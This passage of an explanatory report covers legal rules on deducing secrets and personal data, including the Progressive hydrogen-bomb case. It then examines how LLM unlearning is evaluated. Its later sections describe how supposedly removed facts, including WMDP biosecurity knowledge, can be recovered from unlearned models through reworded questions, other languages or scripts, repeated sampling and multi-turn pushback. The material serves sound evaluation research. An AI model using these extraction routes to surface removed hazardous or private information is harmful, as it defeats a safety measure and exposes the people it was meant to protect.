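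The EU may still change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments under which data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The member states' governments opposed this change and kept the existing definition in their negotiating position of October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position then.

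### Harmless items that add up to a secret

US secrecy rules explicitly address what can be deduced. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out what government information officials may classify. It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office issued new appeal procedures under it. The office's director explained the procedures in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*.

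Section 1.7(e) of the order allows officials to classify a document that combines unclassified items if the combination reveals "an additional association or relationship". That relationship must itself meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. For example, suppose a staff directory shows that an engineer works on submarine sonar, and a travel log shows that she has visited the same shipyard every month since March. Neither document is secret, but together they suggest where the navy is refitting its submarines.

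The general standards limit this power. Only an official with the authority to classify information may do so. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction. The official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the official may not classify it. Officials also may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, or classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security.

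The order restricts the combination but not its parts. A federal regulation, in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, defines a compilation as an aggregate of "pre-existing unclassified items", so the directory and the travel log can both stay unclassified. A foreign analyst who obtains both can combine them without seeing the classified version. The rule therefore protects a secret only while outsiders lack one of the items or don't think of combining them. Deep unlearning could not leave both parts in the model, because the model could still connect them.

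The ownership condition also means that the order gives officials no power over a private citizen who works only from newspapers and textbooks.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act includes no such condition in its definition of "restricted data", which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified them. The government relied on this Act in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), when it asked a federal district court in Wisconsin to stop a magazine from publishing "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had assembled the article largely from public sources.

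In February 1979 the managing editor of *The Progressive* sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that a significant portion was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

The defendants relied on the First Amendment, under which American courts almost never block publication in advance. They argued that any diligent person could find the information, and that other countries already had it or could get it. The editor, Erwin Knoll, believed publication would show that secrecy did not make the country safe.

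The government answered that much of the information was not public and that nobody had published the core of the article before. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, supported the government, swearing that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the manuscript. Morland's success in explaining the weapon did not show that everyone else could do the same. The government also claimed more broadly that it could restrict even information from public sources if someone drew it together in a way that threatened immediate and irreparable harm.

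Judge Robert Warren found that the article contained important concepts missing from the public record. He also accepted much of the argument about synthesis. Some of the material had appeared in scattered sources, but Morland had needed expertise to recognise what was relevant, and had needed to ask the right questions or guess well. Warren reasoned that people with enough knowledge and persistence can discover things from open sources that are not obvious to others. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

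Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner by sparing it some "blind alleys". Only five countries had the weapon, some 26 years after the first American test. As an example of how long a simple mistake can delay people, he recalled that nuclear physicists in the late 1930s took about a year to notice an oversight in a French team's work. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, since that takes a large industry and a group of capable scientists.

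Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. He called this the "disparity of risk". He could see no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. The magazine had cited the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of decisions about Vietnam. Warren considered that case different because the history was old, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had applied. When the parties did not agree to the mediation he offered, he issued a preliminary injunction against the disputed passages on 26 March.

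No higher court ruled on his reasoning. A 1979 Supreme Court opinion on the website Leagle gives 10 September as the hearing date for the magazine's appeal. Other newspapers then published the secret information and the government gave up, according to Middle Tennessee State University's entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in November.

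This outcome partly supports the defendants' claim that others could find the information, although by then people could tell from the lawsuit that it was worth looking for. The case is also a weaker precedent for restricting deductions than the government's broad argument might suggest, because Warren found unpublished concepts in the article and so did not have to decide whether combining entirely public facts in a new way would have been enough.

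### Whose deductions count

The rules differ in how far they follow a chain of reasoning.

| Rule | Who deduces | With what effort | From which other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data after *OT* | Anyone who can read the data | No stated limit | No stated limit; in the case itself, common knowledge about names |
| Identifiability after *EDPS v SRB* | Whoever holds the data or may receive them | Whatever is reasonably likely, given cost, time and technology | Anything they have or can lawfully obtain, including online |
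| Compilation under the executive order | Not specified | Not specified | The other items in the compilation |
| The injunction in *Progressive* | A country that wants the hydrogen bomb | Expert work that the article would shorten | Scattered public sources |

Critics of such rules object that without firm limits they would cover nearly everything, because almost any fact helps somebody to deduce something. A meal order can suggest a person's religion, and a weapons programme depends on physics that students learn from textbooks. If the law had counted everything that a physicist of Taylor's ability could work out, the government could have stopped *Life* from printing the photograph he used for his calculation.

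Each rule puts some limit on which inferences count. The executive order requires a describable harm and favours openness when there is significant doubt. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court acknowledged that the concept of personal data is "not unlimited", and the reasonably-likely test excludes far-fetched ways of identifying someone.

The objection applies most strongly to *OT*. Article 9 has exceptions, including one for substantial public interest, and the case concerned data that anyone could read, but the Court did not limit its reasoning to published data. The Court did not apply the reasonably-likely test, but judges could borrow it and ask how much work it would take to infer the sensitive fact. The result in *OT* would be the same, since guessing someone's orientation from a spouse's name takes little work, but the law would no longer cover inferences that only a determined investigator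 could draw.

A limit based on effort also changes as tools improve. The preamble to the GDPR requires courts to take account of technological developments. A reader might need several hours to identify an unnamed person in a press release by matching it with other web pages. If software can do this in seconds, the same press release may become personal data.

Warren asked how much sooner a country could have the bomb if the article were published, which is closer to the same-capability standard than to deduction. Under this test, a court can restrict a text that saves years of work without restricting textbooks. But somebody has to predict the time saved. Warren had sworn statements from distinguished experts on both sides, and they contradicted one another. He considered appointing his own panel but decided it would only add more opinions.

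## Is a fact gone if a reworded question brings it back?

Researchers can't tell whether a model still contains a fact by reading its weights, so they question it after unlearning and score its answers. The scoring method determines which answers count as the same information, and every common method can indicate that unlearning succeeded while the fact is still in the model.

### Five ways to score an answer

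Suppose a developer has tried to remove the fact that Nora Tesselby has epilepsy, and then asks the model what illness she has.

| Score | What it measures | How the fact can survive a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer is identical to the stored one | "Tesselby suffers from epilepsy" does not match |
| Word overlap | The share of the right answer's words that appear in the same order | "She suffers from epilepsy" scores 0.25, while the false "Nora Tesselby has migraine" scores 0.75 |
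| Probability | How probable the model makes the right answer | The probability of epilepsy falls tenfold, but so does that of every other illness |
| Multiple choice | Which option the model prefers | The model picks "asthma" but names epilepsy when it answers in its own words |
| Judge | Whether another language model finds the right answer in the response | The model says "I don't know" to this question and "epilepsy" to the next |

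Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) give an example of the overlap problem in *Leak@k*. An invented author writes historical fiction, and a model that said "fantasy" in an otherwise matching sentence scored 0.8 out of 1 for overlap. For such questions, they prefer a judge or an entailment score, where a smaller model decides whether a reader would infer the right answer from the response. Both gave the "fantasy" answer zero. Overlap works better when the right answer is a single name or number.

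Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested unlearned models on multiple-choice questions from the biosecurity part of WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge. One model chose a wrong option and then revealed relevant knowledge in its written explanation. Another scored 26%, about what random guessing gives with four options. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", this model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-text answers were gibberish. A score near chance can therefore come from a model that still holds the knowledge or from one that unlearning has broken.

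Entailment scores and judges come closest to the same-statement standard, but they assess only the answers a model happens to give. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, note that each major benchmark uses its own scores, which makes methods hard to compare.

### TOFU and the truth ratio

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark of invented authors that Kim and colleagues used, was an influential early attempt to do better. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this material, and training a reference model without some of them takes little compute. In a first draft, GPT-4 gave most authors birthdays around 1975 and filled their book titles with "echoes" and "whispers", so Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, genre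 and parents' jobs in advance to get more variety.

They were concerned that training inflates the probability of one particular phrasing, so that unlearning might suppress the phrasing and leave the fact. Their truth ratio therefore uses a reworded right answer, *r*, and five false answers, *w*₁ to *w*₅, written in a similar form:

*R* = [⅕ Σ *P*(*wᵢ* | *q*)^(1/|*wᵢ*|)] / *P*(*r* | *q*)^(1/|*r*|)

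Here *P*(*r* | *q*) is the probability of the answer *r* given the question *q*, and |*r*| is the answer's length in tokens. The exponent keeps long answers from scoring badly because of their length. Suppose that, after this adjustment, the model gives "Tesselby suffers from epilepsy" a probability of 0.4 and the false answers an average of 0.1, so the truth ratio is 0.25. If unlearning cuts these figures to 0.04 and 0.01, the probability score improves greatly, but the truth ratio is still 0.25 because the epilepsy answer is still four times as probable as the false answers are on average.

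No single value of the ratio shows that unlearning succeeded, since even a model that never learned the facts gives some answers a higher probability than others. Maini and colleagues therefore compare the unlearned model's ratios on all the forget-set questions with the reference model's. They use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that big. This p-value is the benchmark's "forget quality", and higher is better. For a model trained on all the data, with 20 authors in the forget set, it was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

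None of the four methods in the original paper reached a p-value of 0.05 when forgetting two authors. Some did better on larger forget sets, but by then the models had become unusable. A high p-value is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because it means only that the test found no difference, and with just 40 questions about two authors, the test could miss one.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses forget quality. It calculates the metric over a whole series of removal requests together, so a method scores lower if information deleted earlier resurfaces.

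### Rewording the question

The truth ratio rewords the answer but uses the same question as in training. *SAUL* (2026) describes a version of TOFU that rewords the question and keeps the right answer the same. A language model rewrites each question with a different sentence structure and as few of the original words as possible. None of the new questions are used during unlearning.

The wording of a question can matter a good deal. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives two English questions that ask for the same invented author's name. After unlearning, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.827 for one and 0.621 for the other. This is a single example, but the paper's benchmark covers 25 kinds of rewording, and one of them left the answer most accessible in all three model families tested.

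Under the "same statement" standard, removal has failed if even one rewording brings the fact back, and an average over many rewordings can hide that failure. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) therefore takes the worst result over all rewordings of each question in the forget set. For facts the model should keep, it uses the average, because the model may legitimately phrase a correct answer differently when the question is reworded.

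### Text derived from the forget set

Someone who wants a novel removed may also want the model to lose what it learned about the plot and characters. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether removal scores on a forget set also hold for text derived from it. They had a model repeatedly rephrase sentences from the forget set. They kept a fluent result only if further training on the forget set made it more probable and the model's internal representation of it was far from those of the original sentences.

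Jia and colleagues used three models, two unlearning methods and three forget sets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and biosecurity texts. They calculated seven scores for each combination, most of them based on the probability the model assigns to a text. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average for the derived sentences differed from the average for the forget set by more than half a standard deviation. The derived sentences looked less thoroughly removed in 68 of these cases and more thoroughly removed in nine. Differences this large were most common for the novel, occurring in 38 of its 42 comparisons.

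These results show that the scores depend heavily on how closely the test text resembles the forget set. They are weaker evidence that the novel's content survived. Jia and colleagues searched for sentences that would expose weaknesses in the scores, and they had no reference model trained without the novel to compare the sentences' probabilities against. Training on a novel can also make a sentence more probable because the sentence resembles the novel in style.

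The same problem affects their preliminary experiment with fan fiction. They trained a model on 12 novels and on fan fiction about them, then unlearned one novel. Fan-fiction sentences that were further from the novel in the model's internal representation looked less thoroughly removed. But a model retrained without the novel would still have read the fan fiction, so by the reference-model standard the unlearned model should still know much of it. Jia and colleagues answer that people who want copyrighted or dangerous material removed usually want more removed than the listed texts, and that in those cases a score should reflect the worst result on related text. That aim is reasonable but requires a broader definition of "the same information" than the reference-model standard provides.

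### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks make the model choose the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so an answer that unlearning has made rare can still appear if someone asks often enough.

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers:

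leak@k = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)]

Each *S* is an answer's score between 0 and 1, from any scoring method. If the score is either 0 (no) or 1 (yes), and each answer reveals the fact with probability *p*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 2%, one answer will usually miss the fact, but the chance that at least one of 50 answers reveals it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

In practice *p* is unknown, so Reisizadeh and colleagues collect 200 answers to each question and calculate what share of all groups of *k* answers include at least one that reveals the fact. If four of the 200 reveal it, the estimate for 50 answers is about 0.69. This is slightly higher than the 0.64 for *p* = 0.02 because a group cannot contain the same answer twice.

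Random sampling can make seemingly safe questions leak without much changing the average. In a small model that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors by negative preference optimisation, 19% of the 400 questions leaked when the model always chose the most probable token. With random sampling, 20.5% of answers leaked. But the questions that had seemed safe now leaked in about 11% of answers, while the others leaked less often than before. At the lowest randomness settings, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of answers.

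### Could the right answer be a guess?

A model trained on nothing about Nora Tesselby would probably answer "epilepsy" at least once if asked 128 times what illness she has, so a rare correct answer doesn't prove that the fact survived. To settle this, researchers can put the same questions, the same number of times, to a reference model that was never trained on the fact. Reisizadeh and colleagues did this for TOFU, using the entailment score.

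| Model | Leakage with 1 answer | Leakage with 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| After negative preference optimisation | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Reference model, retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| After BLUR-NPO, a variant of that method | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| After RULE-GradDiff, their own method | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The objection is largely right about the raw numbers. A model with no knowledge of these authors still produced an answer counted as correct for 62% of the questions. Some questions contain strong hints. In a separate test on news articles, one question asked for the new number of a Polish bus route that had been 666. The right answer was 669, and a model retrained without the article also produced it within 64 tries.

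Skow and colleagues correct for guessing by subtracting the reference model's score from both the unlearned model's score and the original model's, then dividing the first result by the second. A result of 0 means that the unlearned model does no better than the reference model, and 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing. For negative preference optimisation in the table, the formula gives 0.31 with one answer and 0.47 with 128. With 128 answers, then, the unlearned model kept nearly half of the original model's advantage over guessing. The leakage is real, but much smaller than the rise from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests.

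The last two methods in the table scored below the reference model, so the models they produce avoid the right answer more than a model that had never learned it would. That counts as success for output suppression, but retraining would not have produced it, and the avoidance may itself reveal what was suppressed. Bronec and Helcl warn that people who can inspect a model's weights may be able to infer which outputs a developer suppressed.

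Later work has adopted the measure, including *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which uses it with 64 answers. Readers can't tell leaks from lucky guesses in such figures unless a reference model's score is given too.

### Conversations of several turns

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested what happens when users tell a chatbot that its answer is wrong, as they often do. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and the biosecurity questions from WMDP. After unlearning, most versions scored about 25% in the first round, the score expected from guessing.

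In one test, Pan and Wang told the model when its first answer was wrong, removed that option and let it choose again. Random guessing would get 50% right over the two tries, 25% on the first and a third of the remaining 75% on the second. The Llama model trained with negative preference optimisation got 70%. On the questions it first got wrong, it chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

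The first-round scores may have been low because some unlearned versions gave the same letter every time. Three versions, from two model families, scored exactly 24.90%, which would happen if each did this. Removing that letter as an option would then force the model to use what it still knew.

Pan and Wang also asked the models to reconsider without telling them whether they had been right, so the prompt didn't reveal the correct answer. The same Llama version's score rose from 25% to 48%, but its Zephyr counterpart stayed at 25%. Asking a series of unrelated sociology questions first had a smaller effect, raising one Llama version's score from 26% to 33%, compared with 67% for the original model.

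Another method, representation misdirection (RMU), held up better. It pushes the model's internal activity on forget-set texts towards a random direction. When the Llama version had to answer again without its first choice, it corrected only 37% of its earlier mistakes. Pan and Wang suspect that RMU makes a model rigid and leaves the knowledge in place, because this version changed its answer only 18% of the time when told it was wrong, while the original model almost always did. Rigidity does not fully explain the 37%, because the model had to choose a different option in that test, but it could still have defaulted to another fixed letter.

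Chance is also a weaker baseline than a reference model trained without the hazardous texts. Such a model could still rule out implausible options, as people often can in subjects they have never studied. Some of the gap between 60% and 33% may come from this kind of reasoning, but Pan and Wang did not train a reference model, so we don't know how much.

### How the training text affects removal

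Two models that hold the same fact can respond differently to the same unlearning method because they learned the fact from different texts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained models on identical facts about invented people and varied only how the texts presented those facts. They tested the models on wordings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning, so their results concern the facts themselves rather than one wording of each.

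Training a model on several wordings of a fact makes the fact easier to recall from a new wording. A Llama model trained on one wording of each fact assigned an average probability of 0.47 to the correct completion of a new wording. Training on three wordings raised this to 0.68.

Wu and colleagues measured removal by unlearning the target facts more and more strongly and tracking how quickly the model lost them and the facts it should keep. Each run's score is 0.5 if the model loses both sets of facts at the same rate, and higher if it loses the target facts faster. The results below are for gradient ascent with one text per target fact.

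| How the training text presented the facts | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three wordings for target facts only | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Three wordings for retained facts only | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three wordings for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Passages that mix several facts; remove single facts | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| The same passages; remove everything about a person | 0.56 | 0.55 |
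| Passages with one fact per sentence; remove single facts | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Repeating only the target facts in different words made them harder to remove selectively. Well-known facts are usually in this position, because many websites state them in their own way. Rewording every fact helped selective removal, or at least did not hurt it. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way, which a removal method can exploit. They did not test this explanation directly, and some of the differences are only about 0.01 or 0.02.

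Learning facts from the same passage has a larger effect. If a biography says in one sentence that Nora Tesselby writes novels, grew up by the sea and has epilepsy, the model learns all three facts from the same words. Earlier research that Wu and colleagues cite found that the model's internal representation of a person's name can come to carry everything the passage says about them. An update that weakens the link from her name to epilepsy then tends to weaken the link to her novels too. In the experiment, gradient ascent removed the facts meant to be kept at about the same rate as the target facts. Putting each fact in its own sentence restored most of the difference between the two rates.

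The one exception was gradient ascent, which still worked to some extent on passages made from TOFU (0.58). The models were also small and learned the facts in a short additional training run instead of their main training. But if the pattern holds more widely, benchmarks that teach one fact at a time make removal look easier than it would be for ordinary documents. Developers could separate sensitive facts from the rest before training, but they would have to guess which ones people will later want removed. Wu and colleagues point out that some celebrities may want family details from their Wikipedia pages removed from a model, while others may want them kept.

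## Is a fact gone if another language still yields it?

Rewording a question usually keeps the names and many of the other words, but translating it can change nearly every token. If a model stored the fact that Nora Tesselby has epilepsy once for all languages, removing it in English would remove it in German too. If it stored a separate copy for each language, the German one would survive. The experiments suggest that storage is partly shared, so a test in one language is weak evidence about the others.

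Researchers choose up to four languages for such an experiment: the language the model learns the fact in, the one they remove it in, the one they ask about it in, and the one the model answers in. They choose differently, which explains some of their disagreements.

### Shared processing, separate wording

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU's questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about these authors in one language, then trained it to reply "I don't know" to questions about two of them. An entailment model scored the answers out of 100.

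Before unlearning, the model that had been taught the facts in English scored 93 in English but only 10 to 15 in the other languages. When the researchers told it to reply in English, its score rose by 61 points on German questions and by 27 to 30 points on Chinese, Russian and Turkish ones. The model could often retrieve the fact when asked in another language, and failed mainly at expressing it in that language.

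Unlearning in one language can also lower a model's score in another. A model taught in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and 11 in English. Unlearning the two authors in English, where it could barely answer, still cut its Turkish score by 55 points. Across all the language pairs, the effect tended to be larger where switching the answer language had helped more (a correlation of 0.50). But for the model taught in Chinese, unlearning in any of the other four languages did not lower the Chinese score.

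Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for a question and its translation. The states were similar in the early and middle layers and diverged in the late ones, where the model's output words are determined. Unlearning also changed mainly the late layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because even unrelated questions produce fairly similar states, and in a second analysis, unlearning had already shifted the states for Chinese questions by layer 10.

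In a stronger test, the researchers tried to reverse the change. They trained the model to unlearn a different group of authors and recorded how this shifted its internal states on English questions. They then subtracted that shift from the first unlearned model while it answered. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, a second model, along with some answers in the other languages. Because the shift came from other authors, it could not have supplied the missing facts, which must still have been in the model. The percentages are upper limits because the researchers used the target facts to choose the strength of the correction. They saw the same pattern with gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, so it was not limited to training a model to say "I don't know", which is an obvious case of output suppression.

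Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, used their method UNLEARN, which finds the weight changes that encode the target facts, leaves out any that related facts also depend on, and subtracts the rest. They split those changes into a part common to all the languages and a remainder for each language. Subtracting the common part removed the facts in every language, while subtracting one language's remainder removed them almost only in that language. A multilingual model therefore seems to encode a fact partly in a form shared across languages and partly in a form specific to each one, and a removal method may affect either part.

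### How far removal spreads

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, taught the model Aya-Expanse 8B about the TOFU authors in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Korean and Indonesian. They removed two authors in one language at a time, testing negative preference optimisation and two methods based on gradient ascent. They compared the probability of the right answer in all ten languages before and after each removal.

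They concluded that removal mostly affects the language it is done in, with some spread to other languages that is often stronger in one direction than the other. With one of the methods, unlearning in English reduced the probability of the right answers in Russian to 0.38 of its earlier value, while unlearning in Russian reduced the probability of the English ones to 0.20. Unlearning in Farsi reduced the Arabic figure to 0.31, but unlearning in Arabic barely affected Farsi. The three methods produced similar patterns, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between them.

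One of the invented authors had won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, the model gave a made-up prize, the "Pearl of the Persia award", when asked in English, but still gave the Goncourt when asked in French. Unlearning in French removed the answer in both languages. The French reply then only repeated a garbled version of the author's name, so part of this wider effect was damage to the model.

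Removal spreads slightly better between languages with similar grammar. The correlation between grammatical distance and the effect of unlearning was 0.35 to 0.40, which accounts for at most 16% of the variation. Similarity of sound mattered less. Xiang and colleagues found that a shared alphabet and language family both help, and that removal usually spread furthest from English, which dominates most training data. The Russian and English figures from Aya-Expanse show the opposite pattern, so a developer can't assume that removing a fact in English will remove it in every other language.

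The results for national stereotypes differed from those for facts about authors. When Farashah and colleagues trained the model in English to avoid stereotyped answers, it chose such answers less often in all ten languages and picked "Unknown" more often. But this training rewarded neutral answers, so the model may have kept the stereotypes and learned a general habit of choosing "Unknown".

### A pass in one language and a fail in the next

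Some of these studies report how much a score fell but not how far it should have fallen. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, instead used TOFU's forget quality, which compares the model with a reference model. They counted removal as successful if the p-value was above 0.1. The table gives their results for Llama 3 after using UNLEARN on 20 authors.

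| Language of removal | English questions | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Spanish | 0.182 | 0.271 | 0.193 | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

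Removing a fact in English, Spanish or Italian also passes tests in the other two languages, but it fails in Hindi. Removal in Hindi doesn't carry over to the other three. A developer who removed a fact in one of the European languages and tested only in those three would report complete success.

The pass threshold makes some of these contrasts look sharper than they are. After removal in English, the Hindi p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 0.040, so the model had moved most of the way towards the reference model and just missed the threshold. After removal in Hindi, the Italian p-value was 9 × 10⁻⁷, a much clearer failure.

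The script matters even when the language stays the same. Removal in English passed the test for Hindi in Latin letters but not for Hindi in its own script. In a more extreme example, Skow and colleagues unlearned an invented author's genre using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but for the same question in native script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The answer was in native script both times, so the method had blocked one way of asking but left the fact almost intact.

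UNLEARN was the only one of seven methods to pass between English and Spanish in Lizzo and Heck's fuller study. This is weaker evidence about the other six than it seems, because none of them passed in English alone on the same multilingual models. One of the six, FLAT, does show a real gap between languages. On Llama 3, its p-value was 0.084 for English questions, which was nearly a pass, but about 2 × 10⁻¹² for Spanish questions. Applying UNLEARN in every language except one improved the results in the remaining language each time.

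### Scoring a fact in all its languages at once

Scoring each language separately can hide how many facts a model still reveals across languages combined. Suppose a model answers half the target questions in English and half in German. These may be the same questions, or the two halves may not overlap, in which case a bilingual user can get every answer. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) designed two scores that track each fact across all its languages.

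In one study, researchers wrote 19 questions about each of 200 invented people, 3,800 in all, and translated them into nine more languages. Llama 3.1 8B learned and unlearned the facts in eight of the ten languages. They used the other two, Afrikaans and Spanish, only for testing, to see what happens to facts that carry over to languages in which the model was not taught them.

The *knowledge separability score* measures how well one can tell removed facts from retained ones. Each fact *i* first gets a forgetting score over the set of languages *L*:

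*Sᵢ* = 1 − (1/|*L*|) Σ *c*(*i*, *l*)

Here *c*(*i*, *l*) is 1 if the model answers correctly in language *l* and 0 otherwise. A second version uses the probability of the correct answer instead. The separability score is the probability that a randomly chosen target fact has a higher *S* than a randomly chosen retained fact, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance level.

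Suppose a hypothetical test covers two target facts and two retained facts in eight languages. The model still answers the first target fact in two languages and the second in five, so their forgetting scores are 0.75 and 0.375. It answers one retained fact in all eight languages (a score of 0) and the other in four (0.5). The target fact has the higher score in three of the four possible target-retained pairs, so the separability score is 0.75. The exception is the pair with the second target fact (0.375) and the second retained fact (0.5).

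The *knowledge persistence score* measures how much of the knowledge a model has lost in one language is still available in others, so a lower score is better. It takes the target facts that the model no longer gets right in, say, English, finds the share that it gets right in each comparison language, and averages those shares. If the model no longer gets 30 facts right in English, but still gets six of them right in Afrikaans and nine in Spanish, the shares are 0.2 and 0.3 and the score is 0.25.

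When negative preference optimisation was used to remove 1% of the facts, probability-based separability was 0.99 in the eight trained languages and 0.70 in the two others. With 5% to remove, it fell to 0.65 and to 0.51, which is no better than chance. Average persistence across the trained languages was 0.15 with 1% to remove, 0.37 with 3% and 0.31 with 5%. In the 3% case, an average of 44% of the facts that seemed gone in Tamil were still available in the other trained languages, compared with 17% of those that seemed gone in English.

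Hwang and colleagues also calculate a stricter version of separability (the area under a precision-recall curve), which suits cases where retained facts far outnumber targets. When 1% of the facts were to be removed, pruning, which deletes parts of the network, scored 0.91 on ordinary separability but only 0.12 on the stricter version. The stricter score was low because pruning had raised the forgetting scores of many facts that were supposed to stay.

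Neither score checks what the model could answer before the removal. If the model never learned to give a fact in Afrikaans, the fact cannot persist there, so the persistence score looks good even though the removal didn't cause this. If the model answers neither target nor retained facts in a language, nothing distinguishes the two and separability falls towards 0.5, which makes the removal look worse even though no target fact leaks. Part of the gap between Tamil and English may also come from not checking the original model, since the facts that seem gone in Tamil include any that it could never express in Tamil. Counting only the facts that the original model answered correctly in both languages would fix most of these problems.

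### Testing in 174 languages

Skow and colleagues tested far more languages, translating their questions into 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them with little text available for training. They trained three small models, of 3 to 4 billion weights each, on the TOFU facts in one of 27 languages at a time. They then unlearned the facts in that same language, stopping once the model had lost at least 95% of its advantage over its reference model. This fixed stopping point keeps a method from looking thorough in other languages only because it ran longer.

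In the table, 100% means the model does no better than the reference model. SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Removal in the trained language | Removal when question and answer are in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Advantage left in the worst language |
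|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |

The share of other languages in which the gap closes about as fully as in the trained language ranges from 18% to 71%, depending on the method. The paper's summary gives a figure of less than 20%, which is true only of RMU. GradDiff does best partly because it overshoots. Its average of 110.5% means the models gave the right answers less probability than their reference models did.

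Some of the languages that still yield removed knowledge are widely spoken. The researchers recorded which language kept the most knowledge in each of 70 models per removal method. After RMU, it was Russian in 27 models, English in ten and standard Arabic in six. After SimNPO, no language stood out. Kannada came first in five models, and North Levantine Arabic and Kamba, a Kenyan language, in four each. A developer could reasonably add Russian to a standard test, but no short list of languages would have caught most of SimNPO's failures.

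The obvious remedy is to unlearn the facts in every language. In models that had learned the facts in six languages, unlearning in English alone left the full answer in 55% of responses. Unlearning in all six reduced this to 14%, but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%. Skow and colleagues add that unlearning in every language does more harm to retained facts, but their figures give this only limited support. The damage was 0.130 with all six languages and 0.129 with English alone. It was lower, at 0.105, only for the best set of three languages, which they picked after seeing the results.

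Their own remedy, COVER, chooses in advance which languages to remove a fact in. It uses harmless facts to measure how much closer the model's internal state for a question is to its state for the translated question than to its states for other questions in the second language. A large difference suggests that removal in the first language will also work in the second. COVER then picks the three languages from which removal should spread best to the rest, with the help of a ranking learned from earlier removals.

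On new removal requests, COVER reduced what remained in the other three languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with an average choice of three, but 27% to 45% of the original advantage was still there. In a separate test of written answers in all six languages, about a quarter disclosed the target fact in full. On real news articles with human translations, the reduction was only 6.1% for one model and 2.6% for another. COVER is useful when removal is limited to three languages, but it doesn't prevent facts from being recovered in the others.

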